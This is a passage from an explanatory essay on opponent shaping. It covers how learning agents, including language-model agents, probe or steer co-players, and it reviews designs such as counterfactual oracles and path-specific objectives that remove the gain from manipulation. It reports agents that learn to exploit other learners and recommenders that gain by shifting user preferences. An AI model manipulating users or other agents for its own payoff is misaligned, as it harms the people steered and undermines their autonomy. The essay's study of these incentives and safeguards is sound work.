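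Weis and colleagues also told each agent at the start whom it was facing and, if the opponent was a simple program, the exact probabilities it used. Cooperation between the learning agents collapsed into mutual defection. The agents no longer needed to work out their opponent's policy during play, so they didn't develop the adaptability that made it possible to steer them. As with the open look in Chicken, more information left the players worse off, but here it did so by changing what they learned in training. Removing the simple programs also led to mutual defection.

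The results also depended on the training method. One method used a model of the game to simulate 15 rounds ahead before each move. The other was A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. In the second stage, the A2C extorter averaged about 1.25 per round against its victim, compared with about 0.9 for the other method. But each extorter faced a victim trained by the same method as itself, so Weis and colleagues could not tell whether A2C had produced a better extorter or an easier victim. In the third stage, the A2C agents at first moved towards cooperation, but some pairs later fell back into defection, depending on the random seed.

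### Shaping among language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) applied the long-game approach to language models. Both players were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small model released in 2024, and chose each move by producing a single word or letter. A trial consisted of five episodes of 20 rounds. The ordinary learner updated its parameters after every episode and saw only the last round's moves. The shaper updated only after the whole trial and also saw a running count of each outcome.

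After training, each pair played 100 games. The table gives average payoffs per round.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its co-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, altered for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

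In the prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gets 4, so the shaper's 3.96 in the main experiment was close to the most that the game allows. In a second set of experiments, with co-players that varied in how inclined they were to cooperate at the start, the average was 3.97. The shaper cooperated often at first, then much less. It held that lower rate for a while, which kept the co-player cooperating, and then exploited the co-player almost completely.

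The shaper is exploiting its co-player, which ends up with much less than the 1 it would get from mutual defection. The co-player could have guaranteed itself at least 1 in every round by always defecting, so its regret is at least 0.9 per round. A no-regret learner could not keep scoring so low. The shaper's 3.96 therefore shows how far it had led this particular learner by the end of training, and it may not do as well against one that learns more reliably.

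In the last two games, shaping raised both players' payoffs. In the stag hunt, nine in ten pairs of ordinary learners settled on hunting hare, the safe but less rewarding choice, while every pair with a shaper hunted stag. In the altered prisoner's dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues doubled the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, so the shaper no longer had a reason to defect on a cooperator. This result shows that an agent with a reason to want cooperation can teach it to an agent that has no such reason, but it doesn't show that a self-interested shaper would do this with the original rewards.

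To check whether the shaper won only because it saw more, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave an ordinary learner a count of the outcomes in the current episode. This made almost no difference in the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies. In Chicken, the better-informed learner's apparent advantage, an average of 2.60, fell to 1.00 when they relabelled the co-player's moves, which also changed the co-player's starting policy. The shaper averaged 2.98 against co-players with three different starting policies, including the one produced by relabelling.

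This control comes closer than most to separating learning from steering, but the shaper had more information as well as a longer training horizon. Its count continued throughout the trial, while the ordinary learner's restarted with every episode. A stricter control would give an ordinary learner the shaper's full count but train it only for the current episode. This would matter most in matching pennies, where the shaper's payoff depends only on predicting the co-player's next move. The shaper's 0.99 there could come from making the co-player predictable or from spotting a pattern that already existed.

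The shapers also needed more careful tuning than their co-players. Garcia Segura and colleagues adjusted the shaper's learning settings for each game because results varied widely between runs with the default settings. The ordinary learners kept the same settings in every game except matching pennies.

### Advantage Alignment

LOLA's computing cost grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for large language models. *Advantage Alignment*, first published in 2024, avoids this cost by steering through the co-player's *advantages*. An action's advantage is how much better it is for an agent than that agent's average action in the same situation. The method assumes that the co-player is more likely to choose actions with a higher expected long-term payoff. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*,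 use it to train each agent as though its advantage at time t were

A₁(t) + βγ · A₂(t) · Σ γ^(t−k) · A₁(k),

where the sum runs over all earlier times k. A₁ and A₂ are the advantages of the agent and its co-player, β sets the strength of the shaping, and γ discounts events further in the past.

Suppose β is 0.2, γ is 0.9, and an action lowers the agent's payoff by 1 but raises the co-player's by 4. If the agent has recently done well and the sum is 2, the adjusted advantage is −1 + 0.18 × 4 × 2 = 0.44, and training encourages the action. If the agent has recently done badly and the sum is −2, the adjusted advantage is −2.44, and training discourages it. The agent learns to help the co-player when things have been going well and to hurt it when they have been going badly, much like tit for tat.

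Piche and colleagues first trained several language models with ordinary reinforcement learning on three games: a prisoner's dilemma with disguised labels, a game about dividing items, and a similar game in which players could send messages. All of them became greedy, even though such models usually start fairly cooperative. The greedy agents could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model from OpenAI, when it used little reasoning. Models trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated with each other and punished greedy players.

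In a further test, an ordinary learner trained against a fixed model that had been trained with Advantage Alignment. The learner did not find a way to exploit the model and moved towards cooperation. The model could respond to moves within a game, but its parameters were fixed, so it could not adjust its policy as the learner changed. The result resembles the guarantee against no-regret learners, where a prober who keeps to one policy can teach the co-player to respond to it.

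The training formula uses the co-player's advantages, and therefore its rewards, which a real prober seldom knows. After training, the model needs only what it can observe in the game.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a simulated economy with five companies and three investors over 100 years. Companies can spend money to reduce climate risk, which benefits all of them but costs only the company that pays. In the original simulation, this created hardly any conflict of interest, so Duque and colleagues made the spending 70 times as effective at reducing risk. Cooperation was then valuable, but companies still had little reason to pay for it themselves.

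Agents trained with Advantage Alignment ended with more total wealth than ordinary learners, even when the ordinary learners' investors received extra rewards for supporting climate-friendly companies. They also spent less to bring climate risk down to the same level, 0.48, the lowest the simulation allows. They shared the cost, spending when the risk rose and stopping afterwards. Training ordinary agents to maximize everyone's total reward worked with up to two companies and two investors, but failed in larger groups.

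It is unclear how much of this success comes from steering. Duque and colleagues attribute at least part of it to an error in the agents' advantage estimates. During training, an agent's estimate of its expected payoff lags behind its improving policy, so its payoffs keep exceeding the estimate. The sum in the formula is then positive on average, and the agent gives weight to the others' gains regardless of how they have behaved. This is close to rewarding each agent for the group's success. The effect fades as the estimates catch up, but by then it may already have kept the group from settling into defection.

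The compared methods also differed in parameter sharing, not just in formula. With Advantage Alignment, all the companies shared one set of parameters, and so did all the investors, while the ordinary learners each had their own. Duque and colleagues chose this setup because sharing improved their method's results and worsened those of the ordinary learners. But companies that share parameters always learn together, so each is partly steering a copy of itself. The experiment also measures the wealth of the whole economy when everyone uses the method, so it provides little evidence about what one prober would gain by adopting it alone.

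### Rewarding influence or information directly

A designer can reward an agent for influencing its co-player, without waiting for that influence to improve the agent's results. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Natasha Jaques and colleagues compare the co-player's probable next move, given the agent's action, with an average over the other actions the agent could have taken. The larger the difference, the larger the agent's reward. Averaged over the agent's actions, this reward equals the *mutual information* between its action and the co-player's next move, which measures how much knowing one helps predict the other.

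Suppose the prober in the coordination game can send one of two signals before the real round. The co-player chooses A 90% of the time after the first signal and 10% of the time after the second. If she sends each equally often, he chooses A 50% of the time overall, and either signal earns her the same influence reward, 0.53 bits. But she can expect 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 by choosing A after the first signal, and only 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 by choosing B after the second. The influence reward measures how much she changes his behavior, but not whether the change benefits her.

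Jaques and colleagues tested the reward for influence in two games about shared resources, and groups that received it earned more in total than groups of ordinary learners. They also tested agents that could see the others' actions but received no reward for influencing them, which separates the effect of the reward from the effect of seeing those actions. However, all the agents were learning at once, so the experiment has no co-player whose behaviour was unaffected by the influence.

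*Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration* (Tonghan Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares the two ways of measuring influence. One method rewards an agent for any effect on what happens to its partner, measured by mutual information. The other counts an effect only to the extent that it changes the partner's expected return, which is called the *value of interaction*. In one task, two agents have to get into the next room, but the door stays open only while someone stands on a switch. Standing on the switch counts on both measures because it lets the partner through. Blocking the partner in an empty corner would count on the first measure but hardly at all on the second. Both methods reward exploration within a team, so neither shows whether an agent would steer a partner against the partner's interests.

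A study of robots comes closest to separating learning from steering. In *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (2020), Annie Xie and colleagues consider a partner or opponent that changes its strategy between interactions, partly in response to what the robot did. The robot compresses the last interaction into a short numerical summary and uses it to predict the strategy it will face next. It then chooses actions to maximize its reward over the whole series of interactions. In air hockey, for example, the robot can lead its opponent to aim where the robot blocks best.

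Xie and colleagues compare this robot with one that makes the same kind of prediction but maximizes its reward only in the current interaction. The second robot uses what it learns about the other agent but doesn't plan to steer it. They report that the first robot did better. The difference in reward is what planning to steer adds for a prober who can already predict her co-player, which corresponds to counting learning first. It doesn't measure the whole effect of steering, because the other agent still reacts to the second robot's moves, so that robot may influence it by accident.

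## How can one tell why an agent probes, and can the gain from steering be removed?

An onlooker who sees a prober run a trial can't tell whether she wanted to learn about the co-player or to change him. The onlooker can find out more by removing one of these two gains, making sure the prober knows it is gone, and seeing whether she still accepts a loss to run the trial.

The ten-round coordination game shows what to expect. Half of all co-players are again B-types, each of whom switches to A after a trial with probability 0.8, and the trial is worth 8.8 to the prober. Four changes to the conditions can serve as tests:

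1. Tell her his type before she decides whether to run the trial.
2. Hide his reaction to the trial from her.
3. Stop him from learning, so that the trial can't change his policy.
4. Let the trial take place as usual, then wipe his memory of it before the real rounds.

The table gives the most she should pay for the trial in each case. In the right-hand column, B-types never switch, so the trial can only inform her.

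| Condition | B-types may switch | B-types never switch |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 8.8 | 1 |
| She knows his type | 7.8 | 0 |
| She can't see his reaction | 8.8 | 0 |
| He can't learn | 1 | 1 |
| He forgets the trial | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the trial costs 5 and B-types may switch. She should still run it if she can't see the reaction, but not if he can't learn or forgets the trial. A prober who can gain only information does the reverse, as long as the trial costs less than 1.

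The figure of 7.8 is an average over his two possible types. The trial is worth 15.6 if she knows he is a B-type and nothing if she knows he is an A-type, because an A-type already does what she wants. A prober who loses interest on hearing that he is an A-type may therefore have wanted either to learn his type or to steer him. If she hears that he is a B-type, she will stop if she wanted information and become keener to probe if she wanted to steer. For this test to work, the onlooker must also tell her everything she could learn from his reaction. If she knows what he usually chooses but not how he reacts to provocation, she may still probe to find out.

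The co-player shouldn't know about the change, because he may adapt to it. Weis and colleagues informed all their agents at once, so the collapse of cooperation that followed can't show whether any agent had cooperated to gain information.

A prober may need both information and steering for a trial to be useful. Take the co-player who tosses a coin before every choice but repeats whatever he did in a trial. If there is only one real round to play, either hiding his reaction from her or stopping him from learning makes the trial worthless to her. An onlooker who tried only the first would conclude that she wanted only information, and one who tried only the second would conclude that she wanted only to steer.

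### Why stopping parameter updates is not enough

A language model still adapts to its conversation after its parameters are fixed, which is the usual way to stop a program from learning. Similarly, the frozen agent that Weis and colleagues' extorter exploited still adapted during a game. A prober who keeps probing such a co-player may therefore be steering it through the transcript. To rule this out, the onlooker has to delete the trial from the co-player's input and any notes it keeps, and reverse anything else the trial changed.

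A cleaner method is available when the co-player is software. The onlooker can copy the co-player before the trial, run the trial on the copy, and have the prober play the real rounds against the original. The prober sees how a co-player with exactly the same policy reacts, but the trial does not affect the original.

Memory matters even for a co-player who never learns. The unforgiving player in the prisoner's dilemma follows one fixed rule, so stopping his learning doesn't change how he plays, but wiping his memory keeps him from retaliating against the prober.

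Stopping all learning can also remove too much. If a B-type reacts to the first A he sees, whether in the trial or in a real round, the trial is worth only 1.8. If he forgets only the trial, it is worth nothing, because she plays A in the first real round whatever she saw in the trial, and he reacts to that. If he can't learn at all, the trial is worth 1, because she can no longer change a B-type and does better by playing B with him from the start. An onlooker who ran only this last test would attribute more than half of the trial's value to information, although she had no use for the information while he could still learn.

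### Retraining the prober or watching its habits

All four tests assume that the prober responds to the new conditions. A person can respond as soon as someone explains them, but a trained program may repeat what it did before.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition of an agent on this difference. It defines an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. A thermostat alone doesn't qualify, because it would go on switching the heater on in a cold room even if someone had rewired the heater to cool. The thermostat and its designers together do qualify, since the designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Similarly, for most trained programs, the paper counts the training process as an agent but generally not the fixed policy it produces.

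Their example is a mouse on ice that can go left or right. It ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right therefore gets it the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the cheese is on the left 90% of the time instead, going right succeeds only 30% of the time. A mouse that has many rounds to learn this will start going left. If the experimenter moves the cheese for a single round after the mouse has settled into going right, it will still go right, and the experimenter learns nothing from its choice about whether it was after cheese.

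Likewise, if a program trained to probe co-players that learn opens with its usual probe against a frozen co-player, the behavior may simply be carried over from training. Retraining the program against frozen co-players would be more informative. If the probing disappears, the original training probably produced it because of the gain from steering.

Even then, the retrained prober is a different program and may have dropped the trials by chance. The onlooker should also retrain some probers under the old conditions, from different random starting points, to see how often that happens. Adding a small penalty for the trial also helps. The proofs by Kenton and colleagues assume that an agent never switches between two equally good policies for no reason. Real training can easily produce such switches, and a penalty makes ties between policies less likely.

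### From incentive to intention

An instrumental control incentive depends on the situation and its optimal policies, so it doesn't show what a particular agent is trying to do. Carey and colleagues describe incentives as an imperfect guide to behaviour, one that assumes the agent is smart enough to do what serves its goals. A farmer who doesn't know that her neighbour picks up habits may have an incentive to influence his spring work and never act on it. She may also influence him without meaning to.

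Under the definition of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024), an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good. In one example, Bob sets fire to his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car, as he knew it would. He would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he still would if her car were going to be destroyed anyway. So he intends to collect the money but not to destroy the car.

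In symbols, an agent following policy π intends to cause the outcomes Y if there is an alternative policy π̂ such that

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U_{Y_π}],

where Y_π means that Y takes the values it would have taken under π. Y must also be minimal, so that no smaller set of outcomes would satisfy the condition. This keeps side effects such as Alice's car out of the set. The full definition also allows an outcome to be guaranteed only in certain chance circumstances.

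The definition covers a single decision, so to apply it to a probe we treat the prober's whole plan as one choice. If a trial reduces her payoff by 5, her plan is worth 37.8 − 5 = 32.8. If co-players changed as they do after a trial, but she neither ran one nor observed anything, she would get 37.8. This is more than her plan is worth, so she intends to change them. If she knew each co-player's type but nobody changed, she would get only 30, so information alone does not fully explain why she runs the trial. Against an A-type, she doesn't intentionally cause him to choose A, because he would have done so anyway.

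For the coin-tossing co-player, suppose the trial costs 0.5, so her plan is worth 2.5. Guaranteeing only that she sees his trial choice, or only that he will repeat it, gives her 2, but guaranteeing both gives her 3, so she intends both. The definition identifies her reasons but doesn't show how much of the gain comes from each.

Ward and colleagues prove that intention and an instrumental control incentive have the same graph test, which requires a directed path from the decision through the outcome to a utility node. The two concepts still differ in particular cases. The contrary co-player chooses A only 60% of the time after the prober has chosen it. Against him, she chooses A and expects 2.4. If he were certain to respond to B just as he does to A, choosing B would give her only 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so she would still choose A. She therefore has an instrumental control incentive on his choice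 but doesn't intend his response, which she would rather avoid.

Intention also depends on what the agent believes, and an observer can rarely inspect a program's beliefs. Ward and colleagues add a behavioural test: the observer guarantees an outcome and watches whether the agent changes its policy. They apply it to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the far right of the level. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of a program trained on such levels, it ignored the coin and ran to the end, so getting the coin had not been its reason for running there. A program trained with coins in many places no longer headed for the end when the coin was put in front of it.

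For a prober, the corresponding experiment is to have someone else run the trial while she is away. That person must not tell her what the co-player will choose, because that would give her the information as well. If a second trial would not change the co-player any further, it could only show her his current choice, and that information is worth 0.2. A prober who had been giving up 5 to steer him should then stop probing.

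The behavioural version agrees with the original definition if the agent behaves optimally under every such change and switches policies only when it gains from switching. At best, language models roughly meet these conditions. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user had said the word, but carried on when the user said "apple" instead. In another conversation, it translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make C-4. More likely, the added sentence made the model recognize the text as dangerous, or give more weight to avoiding harm.

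The same problem can affect a test of a probing language model. A sentence describing the co-player's policy may also make the model treat the situation as a possible evaluation or interpret its task differently. An irrelevant sentence of similar length and tone, like the user's "apple", serves as a control.

### Rewarding the prober as if the co-player had not changed

If the tests show that an agent probes to steer, its designers may want to remove the gain from steering while letting the agent keep learning about others. The obvious way is to calculate its reward as though the co-player had stayed the same. In the ten-round game, the trial is then worth 1, so the prober won't give up 5 to run it. But she will still run a trial if she only has to give up 0.5, and four in five B-types will still switch.

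Everitt and colleagues (2021) propose a design of this kind for the program that picks posts for a user. They would reward it for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, rather than for actual clicks. This cuts the arrow from the user's later opinions to the program's utility. The posts may still change those opinions, but the program gains nothing by changing them.

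The designers need a model that predicts what the original user would have clicked on to cut the arrow. Everitt and colleagues (2021) suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if it were the only one on offer. Kenton and colleagues point out that designers more often fit such models to records of past clicks. Suppose earlier users who saw an infuriating post became angrier and clicked on more of the later posts. A model fitted to their clicks may predict a high total for any series that begins with an infuriating post, and the program will then get more reward by starting with one. The program's policy then depends on how people react to being influenced, although the influence diagram shows no path by which it could gain from influencing them.

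Kenton and colleagues find the missing path by drawing the system as a mechanised game. One arrow runs from the rule for how opinions change to the rule for how the model predicts clicks, and another runs from there to the program's policy. They conclude that the graph tests for incentives are reliable only when no such arrows point to the rules of non-decision variables.

Even an accurate model of the original person becomes outdated if the person changes. Suppose the prober's reward in the ten-round game is calculated from a model of the co-player as he was before the trial. After seeing him play B in the trial, she plays B in every round, and her calculated reward is 2 each time. But if he is one of the four in five who have switched to A, her true reward is 0. Her true average over both types is 22, compared with 29 without the trial.

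### Counterfactual oracles

A forecaster can steer just by answering a question. If a respected program predicts that a company will go bankrupt, investors may withdraw their money and make the prediction come true. Everitt and colleagues (2019) analyse a remedy that Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2017, the *counterfactual oracle*. After someone submits a question, a biased coin determines whether anyone reads the answer. If people read it, the program's reward is zero whatever it said. If nobody reads it, the program later gets 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

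Under this design, the answer can affect the reward only when nobody reads it, and an unread answer cannot influence the world. An answer that people read can influence the world, but the reward does not depend on the answer or its effects, so the program gains nothing from that influence.

Suppose the company has a 95% chance of failing if people read that it will fail, and a 10% chance otherwise. An ordinary forecaster is right 95% of the time if it predicts failure and 90% of the time if it predicts survival, so it predicts failure. A counterfactual oracle is rewarded only for answers that no one reads. For those answers, predicting failure would be right 10% of the time and predicting survival 90%, so it predicts survival.

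The designers don't need a model of the investors, but they must keep the unread answers secret and later find out what the correct answer was. They must also hide the result of the coin flip from the program, or it would have no incentive to answer well when people will read the answer. The program predicts what will happen if nobody reads its prediction, so reading it can still make it wrong. The argument also covers only one question at a time. A program trained to maximize total reward over many questions might use an answer that people read today to make tomorrow's question easier.

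This method can't be used for most probes, because the other agent has to see the probe to react to it. A prober can seal a forecast of her neighbour's choice in an envelope, but she can't learn how he responds to her clearing her half of the ditch if she hides the work from him.

### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalize the idea of rewarding an agent as though something had not changed. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write down a reward for it and if deliberate influence on it can easily do harm, as with a person's political beliefs. The agent is to maximize only the effect of its actions that doesn't pass through the delicate part. For an action a, the objective is

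U(a, Z(ā)),

where ā is a default action and Z(ā) is how the delicate part Z would have developed after it. Everything else responds to a. This cuts the arrows into Z from the agent's actions and from the rest of the world that those actions affect.

In the ditch diagram, the designers would cut the arrow from the prober's autumn work to her neighbour's spring choice, but keep the path that runs through his autumn reaction to what she knows in spring. This works only if his reaction is separate from the lasting change. If her work puts him in a cooperative mood that causes both his autumn reaction and his spring choice, then treating his mood as delicate removes his reaction too. The probe would then appear to teach her nothing.

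The designers need the causal graph, a sensible default and usually a simulation. Experiments alone can't measure the objective beyond a single step, because an action changes the immediate situation, which affects later rewards both directly and through the delicate part, Z. The calculation has to use the changed situation for one route and the unchanged situation for the other, and no real run contains both. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating how Z would develop under a policy that the designers trust. If that is impossible, the designers can use a rule for how Z usually develops, or hold Z at its starting value, as with the model of a user's original preferences.

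The first test of the method was a small game in which an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing in it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. An agent with a path-specific objective treats the person's position as delicate, so it takes the long way and earns 1. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, this agent takes the short way, because it only avoids using the person's position as a means and doesn't try to keep that position constant.

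In a simulated recommendation system with ten types of user and ten types of article, the method slowed the drift in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy. The drift continued because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations changed their preferences somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster because they repeatedly showed users the same topics. Removing the incentive is therefore safe only if the delicate part, here the users' preferences, is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues know of no general way to prove stability. A designer who needs the co-player to stay the same has to limit the change itself, whatever the agent's reasons for causing it.

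### When steering helps both sides

Removing the gain from steering can also remove cooperation. In Garcia Segura and colleagues' stag hunts between language models, both players did far better when one shaped the other. A prober that couldn't gain from changing its partner would have no reason to try.

Path-specific objectives allow this, because the designers choose which arrows to cut. In the recommendation system, Farquhar and colleagues protected users' preferences but let the program build users' loyalty through good service. They describe the choice of what to protect as a complicated ethical decision. Designers can't make that decision from the graph alone, because the same arrow represents the influence of shapers that led their partners to hunt stag and of shapers that exploited their partners in the prisoner's dilemma.

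Whether steering helps the co-player also depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a B-type in the one-round game gets 4 if both choose B, 2 if both choose A, and nothing otherwise. Without a trial, the prober chooses A, he chooses B, and both get nothing. If she gets him to switch, she gets 4 and he gets 2, so both gain. But if she had only learned his type, she would have joined him at B, giving her 2 and him 4. Compared with that outcome, she gains 2 from steering and he loses 2. Anyone who defends steering as good for both sides should therefore compare it with what the prober could have done with the information alone.

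### When nobody knows the graph

All these designs rely on a causal graph that may be wrong. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a program with two parts, an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that predicts how much reward each action will bring. If the graph shows only the critic as an agent, the program seems to have no incentive to influence the world, because the critic's only aim is to predict accurately. But the actor follows the critic's predictions, so together they seek reward. A prober built from one module that forecasts the co-player and another that acts on the forecasts could look equally harmless.

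Kenton and colleagues show how to recover the graph by experiment. The experimenter holds all variables but two fixed, changes one of the two, and checks whether the other responds. The rules that the agents and their surroundings follow also count as variables, so the ditch diagram, with six variables and six rules, has twelve in all. Even if each had only two possible values, the simplest version of the procedure could require 12 × 11 × 2¹⁰ = 135,168 comparisons. Faster procedures exist, and a computer simulation may allow this many tests, but nobody can return a real neighbour to the same starting state that often. The recovered graph is also guaranteed to be correct only if every agent responds optimally to every change.

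Everitt and colleagues (2021) reply that designers often know the most important arrows, because they chose the agent's inputs and objective. That helps less with the arrows inside a co-player that someone else built or raised. Everitt and colleagues (2019) suggest repeating the analysis for several plausible graphs, which is quick. In the ditch example, the designers can cut the arrow from the autumn work to the spring choice without being sure that it exists, because if her work doesn't affect his choice, calculating her reward as though it didn't makes no difference. The risk is that the graph omits other routes. If seeing her clean half also persuades her neighbour to lend her his pump, she still profits from influencing him.
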